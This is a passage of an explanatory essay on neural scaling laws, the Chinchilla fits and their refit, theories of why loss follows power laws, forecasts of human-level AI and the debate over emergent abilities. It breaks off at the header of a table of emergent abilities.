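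The earlier advice differed partly because of the learning rate, the size of the adjustments that training makes to the parameters. It should shrink gradually and become small just as the run ends. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model and read off losses partway through, before the final small adjustments. This made short training look worse than it is and skewed the comparison. Most of their models were also much smaller. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, trace the disagreement to whether the vocabulary parameters are counted. They reproduce one result by counting them and the other by leaving them out. The vocabulary's share of the parameters shrinks as models grow, so the choice changes the slope of the fitted line.

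Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their result by training a large model, Chinchilla, with the same compute DeepMind had used for Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher on nearly every test.

They also fitted a single formula to all their runs:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

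with *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. *E* is the floor, the loss of an ideal predictor. The second term is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters and the third is the penalty for finite training. The exponents are much larger than those of 2020, at least partly because this formula takes off the floor first. Barkeshli and colleagues found that omitting the floor can easily shrink a fitted exponent to less than half.

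For three models of the time, the formula gives:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.061 | 0.251 | 2.00 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

(These are losses on DeepMind's text, as if GPT-3 had trained on it. They are not measurements of GPT-3.)

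GPT-3 was trained on too little data, and the data penalty accounts for four fifths of its avoidable loss. Even with infinitely many parameters, a model trained on GPT-3's 300 billion tokens would only reach a loss of 1.94, the level Chinchilla reached with 70 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model of GPT-3's size needed around 4 trillion tokens. Most of the growth in GPT-4's leaked figures is in training text, which looks like a response to this finding.

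The same estimates make GPT-6 Astra's rumoured size of 10 trillion parameters look odd. A model of that size that uses all its parameters for every token would call for 216 trillion tokens and 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 14 times Astra's estimated compute. If the rumour is right, Astra is either far too large by this standard or, more probably, a mixture of experts.

### The refit

The formula's published constants were wrong, but the advice held up. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the original data points by reading the positions and colours of the dots in a published graph. The formula with its published constants did not fit these points, for two reasons. Rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 had inflated the data penalty by about 13% at typical dataset sizes, and the fitting program had stopped before reaching the best answer. The stated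 margins of error were also far too narrow, since achieving them would have required about 600,000 training runs. One of DeepMind's lead authors confirmed the problem with the program.

The corrected formula is

*L* = 1.82 + 482/*N*^0.348 + 2085/*D*^0.366

At Chinchilla's scale, the old constants implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted both the valley experiments and the ratio DeepMind used to train the model. The new constants imply about 20, which agrees with both. They predict a loss of 2.01 for GPT-3 and 1.97 for Chinchilla, so GPT-3 is still worse, but the gap is about half what it was. An infinitely large model trained on GPT-3's text would reach 1.95, narrowly beating Chinchilla. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later tested the original method under a range of disturbances and again confirmed its guidance.

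The shape of the formula is less certain than the advice. Barkeshli and colleagues object that the formula has little theoretical support and often fits worse than the alternatives. *Skaling* (2026) combines it with the 2020 version. On one full grid of training runs, the combination cut the error in extrapolating to larger models by about two thirds. But it barely improved the most distant extrapolations, which matter most for predicting the performance of a model far larger than any yet built.

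### Predicting GPT-4

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI tested scaling laws by forecasting GPT-4's final loss. Engineers trained a series of smaller models by the same methods, none with more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and measured their loss on company code excluded from training. They fitted the curve *L* = *aC*^*b* + *c* to these results, where *C* is training compute and *c* is the floor on the loss. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, they extended the curve to its full compute without using any partial results from the run. The final loss was very close to the prediction.

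OpenAI did not publish the values of *a*, *b* and *c*, and a company has little reason to report failed forecasts, so a single reported success should not carry too much weight. But the forecast of the loss was accurate over a ten-thousandfold extrapolation, which left a lot of room for error.

Forecasting an ability was harder. OpenAI tried it with HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. It set aside the 15 hardest, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered predictions of GPT-4's performance based on models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. The predictions were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest one. The method also works only for problems that the small models sometimes solve, since a success rate of zero gives nothing to extrapolate from.

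GPT-4 also reversed a trend among earlier models, in which larger models were worse at judging whether a bet was sensible regardless of how it turned out. OpenAI concluded that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict". *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) identifies a difficulty specific to multiple-choice tests, where the score depends on how much probability the model gives to the wrong options as well as to the right one.

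### Why loss follows a power law at all

In 2020 nobody could explain the laws. Kaplan and colleagues compared them to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without reference to its molecules, and hoped for an underlying theory. They wrote that without one it was difficult to tell when to trust the laws. The same problem affects any extrapolation to a much larger model, whether it is meant to reassure people or to alarm them.

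The usual explanation for the scaling laws is that some words, facts and skills are common in the training text and most are rare, with frequencies that roughly follow a power law. If a model learns the common ones first, each one it learns later is rarer, so learning it improves the model's predictions less.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, turned this kind of explanation into a numerical prediction. They measured how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with distance, and how much easier the next token is to guess with more of the preceding text. A model can learn a correlation only if it stands out from chance fluctuations, which shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the amount of text. So if correlations halve whenever the distance doubles, a model needs four times the text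 to make use of context twice as far back. The second measurement shows how much that longer context lowers the loss. The predicted data exponent is the exponent for the gain from context, divided by twice the exponent for the weakening of correlations.

The theory has no adjustable constants, and the slopes it predicted closely matched those of small transformers trained on Wikipedia articles and on short stories written by GPT models. It covers only the case where the amount of data limits performance, and those datasets are tiny compared with what a current GPT model trains on.

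Barkeshli and colleagues found a power law where the usual explanation predicts none. They trained two-layer transformers on random walks through a network of about 8,000 points and 50,000 links, in which each "text" is a list of the points visited. This data contains no power law, yet loss still closely followed one as either model size or the amount of data increased.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, think that the exponents come from the machinery and are the same for almost any text. In their account, three things limit a language model:

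- Training slows down as predictions become confident, because the signal for adjusting the parameters fades. The resulting error falls as the cube root of training time, and hence of data.
- The lists of numbers inside the model have to represent more concepts than they have entries, so the concepts interfere with one another. Doubling the length of the lists halves this error.
- The layers make similar small corrections whose errors average out. Doubling the number of layers halves this error too.

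The exponent for size then follows from the parameter count, which is proportional to the number of layers times the square of the list length. Doubling both multiplies the parameter count by eight and halves the error, so the error is inversely proportional to the cube root of size. If compute is split evenly between size and data, the avoidable loss falls as compute to the power −1/6. The measured data exponents, 0.28 in the original Chinchilla fit and 0.37 in the refit, lie on either side of one third.

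Liu and Gore present this as a hypothesis that needs more testing, and the random-walk study by Barkeshli and colleagues gives some reason to doubt it. As they replaced real language with simpler and simpler imitations, the data exponent stayed near 0.5 but the size exponent changed steadily.

If the exponents depend on the text, a laboratory could make loss fall faster by choosing its text better. Cagnetta and colleagues cite earlier work in which better-chosen text made loss fall faster than a power law. If Liu and Gore are right, however, better data and better designs lower the whole curve but do not make it steeper, unless someone finds a kind of model that their three limits do not apply to.

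### From falling loss to fear

Suppose a laboratory always divides its compute in the best way. With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, its losses would be:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 2.14 | |
| 10²³ | 2.03 | 0.11 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.96 | 0.07 |
| 10²⁵ | 1.91 | 0.05 |
| 10²⁶ | 1.88 | 0.03 |
| 10²⁷ | 1.86 | 0.02 |

The bottom row roughly matches the estimated compute of GPT-6 Astra, and the lower rows are far beyond the training runs used to fit the formula. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the loss that remains above the floor, and requires ten times as much compute as the increase before it. The curve has no sudden jumps at any size, so a scaling law gives no reason to expect the next large model to be drastically different from the last. To improve faster than the table predicts,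 a company needs better methods as well as more compute, and OpenAI's loss figures for 2026 raise the question of whether it found some.

Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) argues that the scaling laws are unimpressive. On the 2020 curve, halving the loss from 6 to 3 took about a million times the compute, and the article calls the laws "a proof of poor but predictable scaling". The comparison is a little unfair, because the loss has a floor that no model could go below. Halving only the part above that floor takes about 50 times the compute by the refit, or 64 times by Liu and Gore's exponent. That is still a large increase, and every further halving requires the same multiple again.

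A larger gap in the argument for fear is that none of these formulas contains a term for ability. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged this by comparing loss to economic growth, where the smooth total doesn't show the particular inventions behind it. They wrote that smooth gains in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability".

The best argument for the fear is that a small drop in loss can accompany a large gain in a particular ability. Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are easy. If one token in a thousand depends on difficult reasoning, such as a long calculation, and a new model raises the probability of getting it right from 1% to 90%, the average loss falls by only 0.0045. That is less than a quarter of the smallest gain in the table, yet it could make a useless model useful to anyone who needs the calculation.

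The percentage drop in total loss understates progress, because the natural unpredictability of text sets a floor that no model can get below. Kaplan and colleagues imagined a similar effect from adding random tokens to every text, which would raise all losses equally and make real progress look smaller than it is. From Gopher to Chinchilla, the predicted loss fell by 3%, but the part above the floor fell by 19% with the original constants and 14% with the refitted ones.

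The test results partly support this. On exam questions in 57 subjects, Hoffmann and colleagues report 60.0% for Gopher and 67.6% for Chinchilla. Forecasters had expected the best score to reach only 63.4% by June 2023, more than a year after Chinchilla appeared. So a small fall in loss accompanied a gain in ability that came earlier than expected. But the gain came from a better way of training a smaller model, with no extra compute. On college mathematics and formal logic, Chinchilla did slightly worse than Gopher.

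GPT-3 scored 43.9% on the same questions, 16 points below Gopher, although the formula puts their losses only 0.01 apart. The two models were trained on different text with different methods, which the formula doesn't account for. Models with nearly the same predicted loss can therefore differ greatly in ability, and some abilities may not improve even when predicted loss falls by much more than 0.01.

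Forethought accepts that the effects of AI on the world may grow much faster than its measured quality, since a model good enough to do a job is worth far more than one that nearly is. The article also describes how progress could become sudden even if the existing curves hold. Someone might discover a learning method that gains far more from each increase in compute, then run it in data centres that companies had built for the old method. The human brain suggests that such methods exist, because it learns without reading the entire internet. A scaling law fitted to today's transformers would not predict that discovery.

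## Projecting the trend to human-level AI

A scaling law predicts the loss a model will reach with a given amount of compute. It doesn't predict when human-level AI will arrive, because nobody knows what loss a human-level machine would have. To estimate a date, forecasters also have to guess how large such a machine must be and how fast the largest models will grow. Most people have based the first guess on the human brain.

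### The brain and the 100-trillion rumour

The brain has about 86 billion neurons, connected by 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. Learning strengthens or weakens a synapse much as training adjusts a parameter, so the two can be roughly compared by counting each parameter as a synapse. By that measure, the brain was between 570 and 5,700 times larger than GPT-3. OpenAI had just made its models 117 times larger in 15 months. Two more increases of that size, at the same pace, would have passed even the high estimate for the brain by the end of 2022.

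People did this sum in public. The blogger daveshap (2021), in *Moore's Law, but on Spice*, put the brain at 100 billion neurons with 7,000 synapses each, or 700 trillion in all. Google had just announced a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, which looked like tenfold growth every three months. At that rate models would have overtaken the brain around September 2021. He doubted that the growth would last, and he called the equation of parameters with synapses a big "if". (Google's model was also a mixture of experts, so its total overstated its size next to GPT-3.)

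The most famous number of this kind came from Andrew Feldman, the head of the chip company Cerebras, who told Will Knight of Wired that, from talking to OpenAI, he understood GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters and would not be ready for several years (*A New Chip Cluster Will Make Massive AI Models Possible*). It is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI gave him the number. Cerebras had an interest in models of that size, having announced hardware in August 2021 for models of up to 120 trillion parameters. Feldman also compared parameters with the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses and put the largest AI clusters of the day at about 1% of a brain, according to VentureBeat's *Cerebras CS-2 brain-scale chip can power AI models with 120 trillion parameters* (2021).

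In *GPT-4: A Viral Case of AI Misinformation*, the writer of the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge admits helping to spread the rumour by turning Feldman's remark into a headline in September 2021. The writer stated Feldman's "about 100 trillion" as fact and changed his "several years" to "a few". Some 100,000 people viewed the article. Sam Altman denied the figure soon afterwards in an online question session, but asked the audience not to repeat what he said, and the writer did not publish a correction until April 2022. Pictures showing GPT-3 as a small dot beside an enormous GPT-4 then began to spread. Two of them received about five million views, mostly after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, months after the correction.

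In January 2023 an interviewer asked Altman about the figure, which he called "complete bullshit", Futurism reported. According to Tech Monitor, he said that the rumours had been that intense for six months and that he had no idea where they came from. He added that people expected an artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI did not have. Ilya Sutskever posted a parody of the dot picture the same week, and The Decoder reproduced it in *OpenAI CEO dampens expectations for GPT-4 and AI text detectors*. If the later leak is right, the rumoured figure was about 55 times too high.

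Some arithmetic would have shown how much compute the projection implied. In 2022, DeepMind advised training models on about 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, a model that used 100 trillion parameters to process each token would need 2 quadrillion training tokens and 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP. That is nearly 60,000 times GPT-4's estimated compute and more than a thousand times GPT-6 Astra's.

### Why a parameter is not a synapse

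Equal numbers of parameters and synapses would not imply equal storage or equal computation. A parameter is fixed once training ends, whereas a synapse is a chemical connection whose strength varies from moment to moment and keeps changing throughout life. GPT-3 also used essentially all of its parameters for every token, while most synapses are idle most of the time.

Much of the brain also performs tasks that language models don't have to. In *The scale of the brain vs machine learning*, Beren (2022) points out that 70 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, a region best known for coordinating movement, and only 16 billion are in the cerebrum. He thinks brains and models can't be compared directly until models perform all the tasks that animals do.

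Parameter counts do not reliably rank even language models by ability, since Chinchilla outperformed the much larger Gopher. The brain also learns from far fewer words than a language model does. A child hears something like 100 million words before adolescence, while GPT-4 reportedly trained on 13 trillion tokens. The brain's ratio of words to synapses is therefore far below the ratio of tokens to parameters that is optimal under the scaling laws.

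If the rumoured figure of 10 trillion parameters is right, Astra has between 1% and 10% as many parameters as the brain has synapses. OpenAI's models have nevertheless solved mathematical problems that everyone who tried had failed to solve. So the brain's synapse count is not a threshold for human-level ability, at least in mathematics, and nothing in particular should happen when a later model reaches 100 trillion parameters.

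### The scaling hypothesis

Gwern Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), written in the weeks after GPT-3, uses a better yardstick, which is how well people predict text. Gwern, an independent writer, argues that once researchers have a simple design that scales, they can train ever larger networks on ever more varied data. Sophisticated behaviour will then emerge because it is the easiest way to do well at the task. He contrasts this with a weaker view, which he ascribes to DeepMind, that researchers must first find the right algorithm for each mental faculty and that compute mainly helps them search.

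Gwern's argument concerns the errors that remain as a model's loss falls. In his illustrative figures, a program that guesses characters at random needs 8 bits for each. Learning which letters are common reduces that to about 5, learning spelling reduces it to 3 or 4, and at about 2 the sentences begin to make sense. People need roughly 0.7. The remaining errors are mistakes such as writing that ice cream in a freezer will "melt", or letting a dead character speak. Each adds almost nothing to the average loss, and a model can eliminate them only if it has the knowledge a reader has. Gwern reasons that a model that predicted every text as well as a person could would have to understand it as well as a person does.

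He had known this argument for years without believing it, because reaching human-level AI might have required more text than exists or impossibly large models. He changed his mind after GPT-3 because the trend had continued without slowing.

He gives his date for human-level AI in a footnote and calls the extrapolation irresponsible. From a few patchy benchmarks, he guessed that GPT-3 made about twice the error of a human. Its loss was 1.73, so a human's would be about 0.86. The compute law published with GPT-3 has an exponent of −0.048, so halving the loss takes 2.2 million times the compute. If the largest training runs kept doubling in compute every 3.4 months, as OpenAI had reported, they would reach that level in 2027. If developers instead waited for the price to fall from about $10 trillion to about $1 billion, they would reach it in 2038.

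The year 2027 no longer looks foolish, but the reasoning behind it turned out to be flawed. The target is about 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP, roughly 700 times Astra's estimated compute. Epoch AI notes that the 3.4-month doubling was probably already breaking down when OpenAI published it. The human benchmark was a bigger problem. Gwern's figure for humans is far below 1.7, which Kaplan and colleagues took to be the text's own unpredictability, a limit no human could beat. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) later found that people did worse at the guessing game than even a small version of GPT-3. Models had apparently surpassed humans at this task years before they could do much of a human's work.

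Gwern also mixed up units in the essay. He wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from 3.3 to 1.73, but the first figure is in bits and the second uses natural logarithms. In matching units, GPT-2's loss was 2.30, so the loss fell by about a quarter. The error doesn't affect his projected date, but correcting it makes GPT-3 stronger evidence for his general view, because the new abilities he admired came with a smaller fall in loss than he thought.

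### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra made the most elaborate attempt to forecast a date using comparisons with the brain, in a 2020 draft report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. She asked when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, meaning a model whose many copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

She did not trust any single comparison with biology, so she used six and weighted them. Epoch AI gives these medians, all for training with the methods of 2020:

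| Anchor | What it assumes | Training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | as much as a brain computes by age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | a brain-sized model that learns from seconds to minutes of experience at a time | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | the same model, minutes to days at a time | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
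| Neural network, long horizon | the same model, days to decades at a time | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | all the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The last 10% covers the chance that every anchor is too low. "Brain-sized" here refers to computation per second of experience, which is a more careful comparison than counting synapses. The horizon is the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model helped. This is a moment for guessing the next word but might be years for learning to run a company, and a longer horizon means each training example requires proportionally more computation. The choice of horizon alone changes the answer by a factor of 100,000.

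Next she projected what developers could afford. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the necessary compute every two to three years, that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years, and that spending on one training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP. The result was a chance of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. She took 2050 as her median.

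Two years later, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) put the probability of transformative AI at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, and moved her median to 2040. Progress had been faster than she expected, and short horizons looked more plausible. She had also lowered her threshold to a model that automated most AI research, since she expected the rest to follow.

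The report's bigger error was in its forecast of effective compute, which is the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently developers use it. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, draws on a comparison of the forecast with Epoch AI's measurements. Cotra predicted that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold, which compounds to an error of about 230 times after five years. Her estimates for spending and chip prices were close. Nearly all of the error was in algorithms, which improved about threefold a year, where she had assumed about 30%.

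She based that rate mainly on one study of an old image-recognition task, for which the compute needed had halved every 16 months, and then chose a slower rate out of caution. She also wrote that she had thought about this component the least of the model's four main ones. Later work found that measured progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task, and the image task was an easy one.

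The medium-horizon anchor is about eleven orders of magnitude above GPT-3. Closing that gap takes twenty years at 3.6-fold growth a year and under eleven years at 10.7-fold. Rerunning a later version of the model with the measured rates gives 2030. The forecast therefore depended mostly on the growth rate and less on the biological anchors. Alexander reports that keeping only the most plausible anchor barely changes the date.

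Adjusted in the same way for threefold yearly progress since 2020, Astra's estimated compute is just under 10³⁰ FLOP in 2020 terms. This is well above the lifetime anchor and about a hundredth of the short-horizon anchor.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) attacks all attempts to forecast human-level AI from comparisons with biology, through an imaginary dialogue with people who make such forecasts. The dialogue begins in 1988 with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who projected strong AI for about 2010, when he expected computers to match the brain's processing power.

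Yudkowsky objects that how much of a resource the brain uses is little guide to how much a machine with a different design will need. The brain runs on about 20 watts, for example, but nobody concludes that human-level AI will arrive once a computer can draw 20 watts. How much compute AI requires depends on what its builders know, which changes over time. He also expected researchers to find some new approach well before brute force became affordable, so he thought Cotra's dates were too late.

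Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism was aimed at assumptions the report explicitly did not make. In Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he argued that the method is useful for setting a rough upper limit on how long transformative AI is likely to take. The limit is the year when training one gigantic model with 2020's techniques becomes affordable. That is a wasteful way to get transformative AI, and a more efficient way would only bring the date forward.

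This defence is fair, but it concedes a lot, because a latest date of 2050 is compatible with AI arriving next year. Many readers still took 2050 as the forecast. Alexander thinks both sides were partly right. The new paradigm has not appeared, and progress has been smoother and more measurable than Yudkowsky's argument suggested. But Yudkowsky had in effect said that AI would come before 2050 either because deep learning succeeded early or because something replaced it, and the first now looks right.

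The blogger Nostalgebraist, one of the quieter critics, came closest to being right. He had argued that the long report's forecast depended on just one or two rates, mainly the falling price of chips. That main example was the wrong rate, but he also briefly mentioned the right one, algorithmic progress.

### Counting orders of magnitude

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, projected progress from past GPT models rather than from comparisons with the brain. He measured the improvement between those models and assumed the next few years would bring as much again.

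Aschenbrenner measured progress in orders of magnitude, each a tenfold increase in effective compute. By his count, training compute was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, and better algorithms added another half. He also counted gains from "unhobbling", his term for changes that let a model use abilities it already had, such as training it to chat, to reason at length or to operate a computer. From GPT-2 to GPT-4 he counted four and a half to six orders of magnitude, plus the step from base model to chatbot, and he likened the overall improvement to going from a preschooler to a smart high-school student. For the four years after GPT-4 he projected another three to six orders of magnitude, with five as his best guess. He reasoned that a second jump of that size, starting from a smart high-school student, would produce a model able to do an AI researcher's job. He therefore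 called artificial general intelligence by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and wrote that the forecast required only a belief in straight lines on a graph.

The trend lines have held up well. From GPT-4 to Astra, estimated compute rose 45-fold in three and a half years, or 0.47 orders of magnitude a year. Algorithmic progress, which Epoch AI puts at threefold a year, adds another 0.48. Together they add up to about 3.3 orders of magnitude from GPT-4 to September 2026, and at that rate the total would reach roughly 4.5 by the end of 2027. Unhobbling has mattered at least as much as he said, since reinforcement learning produced much of the progress while pretraining paused.

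The comparison to school years is a weaker part of the argument. The axis of his graph shows effective compute, and he matched school levels to it by judgement. Equal increases in compute may not give equal increases in ability, and the level after high-school student may not be researcher. A 2026 model can prove a theorem that no professor could and still fail at tasks a competent intern can do, so it doesn't fit any level on his scale.

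Aschenbrenner also thought the fast growth would be brief. A company can go from spending millions to spending billions on a training run only once, and some of the gains in chips and algorithms can't be repeated either. The pace would have to drop by the early 2030s. He concluded that if the jump was coming soon, it would come in the 2020s.

### How long growth can continue

That brings in the premise that all these forecasts share. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each of four limits would allow by the end of the decade:

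| Limit | Largest possible run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Electric power, with data centres in several places | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delay | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Power was the tightest constraint, and Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be possible. That is about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, roughly the same increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The run would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

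**Power and chips.** Astra reached 9.4 × 10²⁶ in September 2026, which still requires about 210-fold growth in a little over four years, or 3.5-fold a year. If OpenAI's flagships keep growing about threefold a year, as they have since GPT-4, they will reach 10²⁹ by the end of 2030. The 4.3-fold yearly growth that Our World in Data reports for notable models since 2010 would take them to 5 × 10²⁹. 80,000 Hours lists, among the sources for *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Epoch AI's finding that the world's AI computing capacity is doubling every seven months. If the largest run keeps the same share of that capacity, it will reach 1.6 × 10²⁹, very near the 2024 estimate.

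So the chips are arriving roughly on schedule, but the electricity supply is less certain. Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute estimated in 2025 that the largest single training run would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030. A large nuclear reactor supplies about one. OpenAI's Stargate programme began with a target of 10 gigawatts spread over several sites. A company with that much power could do such a run only by connecting most of its sites and diverting much of its capacity from customers for some months.

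**Data.** Forecasts of when developers will run out of training text have moved later. In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI warned that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026. In the 2024 version of *Will we run out of data?*, they estimated the stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, adjusted for quality and repetition, and expected developers to use it up between 2026 and 2032. Filtered web pages had proved better for training than they first assumed.

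The earlier worry about running out of data now looks outdated. A commenter on Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* compared the 3.2 trillion tokens then thought to be publicly available with the 22 trillion that Cotra estimated a transformative model would need. Within a year, GPT-4 had reportedly been trained on 13 trillion, and in 2025 Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion. By the 20-to-1 rule, a run that used all 300 trillion tokens would take 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 29 times as much as Astra. At the pace of hardware growth, such a run would come in mid-2029, before power supply becomes the limit. Mixtures of experts may need more text for each active parameter and so reach the data limit sooner.

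Training on the same text more than once helps up to a point. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models on repeated data. Up to four passes were almost as good as fresh text, but further passes helped less and less, and after about forty they no longer helped. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, found that this limit depends partly on how models are trained. With much stronger safeguards against memorising, and several models combined, they matched the usual results with a fifth of the data. They used only 200 million tokens, so it's unclear how much of this carries over to larger datasets.

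Developers can also train models on text written by other models. Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that models trained on the output of models, generation after generation, lose the rarer parts of human writing and eventually produce nonsense. But their main experiments largely replaced the human text, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that the decline stops if developers keep the human text and add the models' text to it. Having models reword existing text seems to work better than having them invent new text. When the Chinese laboratory Moonshot prepared its Kimi K2 model, it found that accuracy on factual questions was 24% after ten passes through the same text and 29% after one pass through ten rewordings of it. In mathematics and programming, a checker can also discard wrong answers, so the remaining text can be better than what the model would usually write.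 These methods don't increase the supply of facts about the world, but they make a hard stop in 2029 less likely.

**Delay.** A training run is a long series of adjustments, and each can start only after the previous one finishes. The layers also have to run in order within each adjustment. Adding chips lets a company process more text per adjustment, but beyond some amount the extra text stops helping. Past a certain size, a model therefore takes too long to train, however many chips are used. Epoch AI put that point at least 3,000 times beyond Astra. If OpenAI has adopted looped layers, the limit is somewhat closer, because each repeat adds time.

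Models seem likely to keep growing until about 2030, but continued growth after that is doubtful. It is less clear how much the growth will improve them. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, another hundredfold increase in compute over Astra's would lower loss by only about 0.02 if methods stayed the same.

### The record of the forecasts

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, did worst, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd had been more bullish than most but expected models to score only 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by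 September.

In January 2026, Cotra predicted that by December the best models would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. A February model already reached about 12 hours, with a very wide margin of error, and she raised her year-end guess to more than 100 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

These errors are in forecasts of benchmarks and revenue over a year or two, during a boom. They don't show that every forecast of human-level AI is too late, and Moravec's was clearly too early. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over its own development, also predicted faster early progress than occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by the same team, estimates that if progress continued at its 2025 pace, the scenario's final acceleration would come between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

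Forecasts then moved earlier again. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In the November update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, every author thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

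The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is at the other end of the range. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May on when AI will outperform the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

Part of the twenty-year gap exists because the forecasts address different questions. The panel's question covers "every occupation", so one profession that is hard to automate can push the date back by decades, while the AI Futures Project's first milestone concerns a single job. The panel also answered before the summer and autumn of 2026, and by Todd's scoring its superforecasters belong to the group with the worst recent record. That is reason to lean towards the earlier dates, though not all the way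 to 2027. The November forecast rests mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory, rather than on the size of coming models.

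## Whether abilities appear suddenly as loss falls

Dates and loss figures don't show what a larger model will be able to do. The third premise is that lower loss brings new abilities, some of them abruptly. Most of the early support for this premise came from graphs in which models fail a test completely until they reach a certain size, then begin to pass it.

### What counts as emergent

Researchers call such abilities emergent. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gave the usual definition, that an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They added that nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models, because those models score no better than chance. The idea goes back to "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson.

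People use the word for three different things:

- **Sharp:** the score stays flat over a wide range of model sizes and then climbs steeply over a narrow one.
- **Unforeseen:** nobody predicted from smaller models that the larger one would have the ability.
- **New in kind:** the larger model does something that smaller models cannot do at all, even badly.

An improvement can be sharp, unpredictable, or surprising to the company that built the model, but these don't always occur together. A company that never tested for an ability will be surprised by it even if it improved gradually. A sharp change can also be predictable, as when water boils. The fear of a sudden superintelligence depends on a very large improvement with all three properties.

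### GPT-3 and the early list

GPT-3 showed few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from solved examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters. This worked for arithmetic, which OpenAI had not set out to teach, but it worked much better in the larger versions of the model. According to Wei and colleagues, GPT-3 first had real success adding and subtracting three-digit numbers at 13 billion parameters, and four- or five-digit numbers at the full 175 billion.

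They collected dozens of similar cases from several companies' models, including Google's LaMDA and PaLM. The table gives the smallest scale at which they found each ability.

| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
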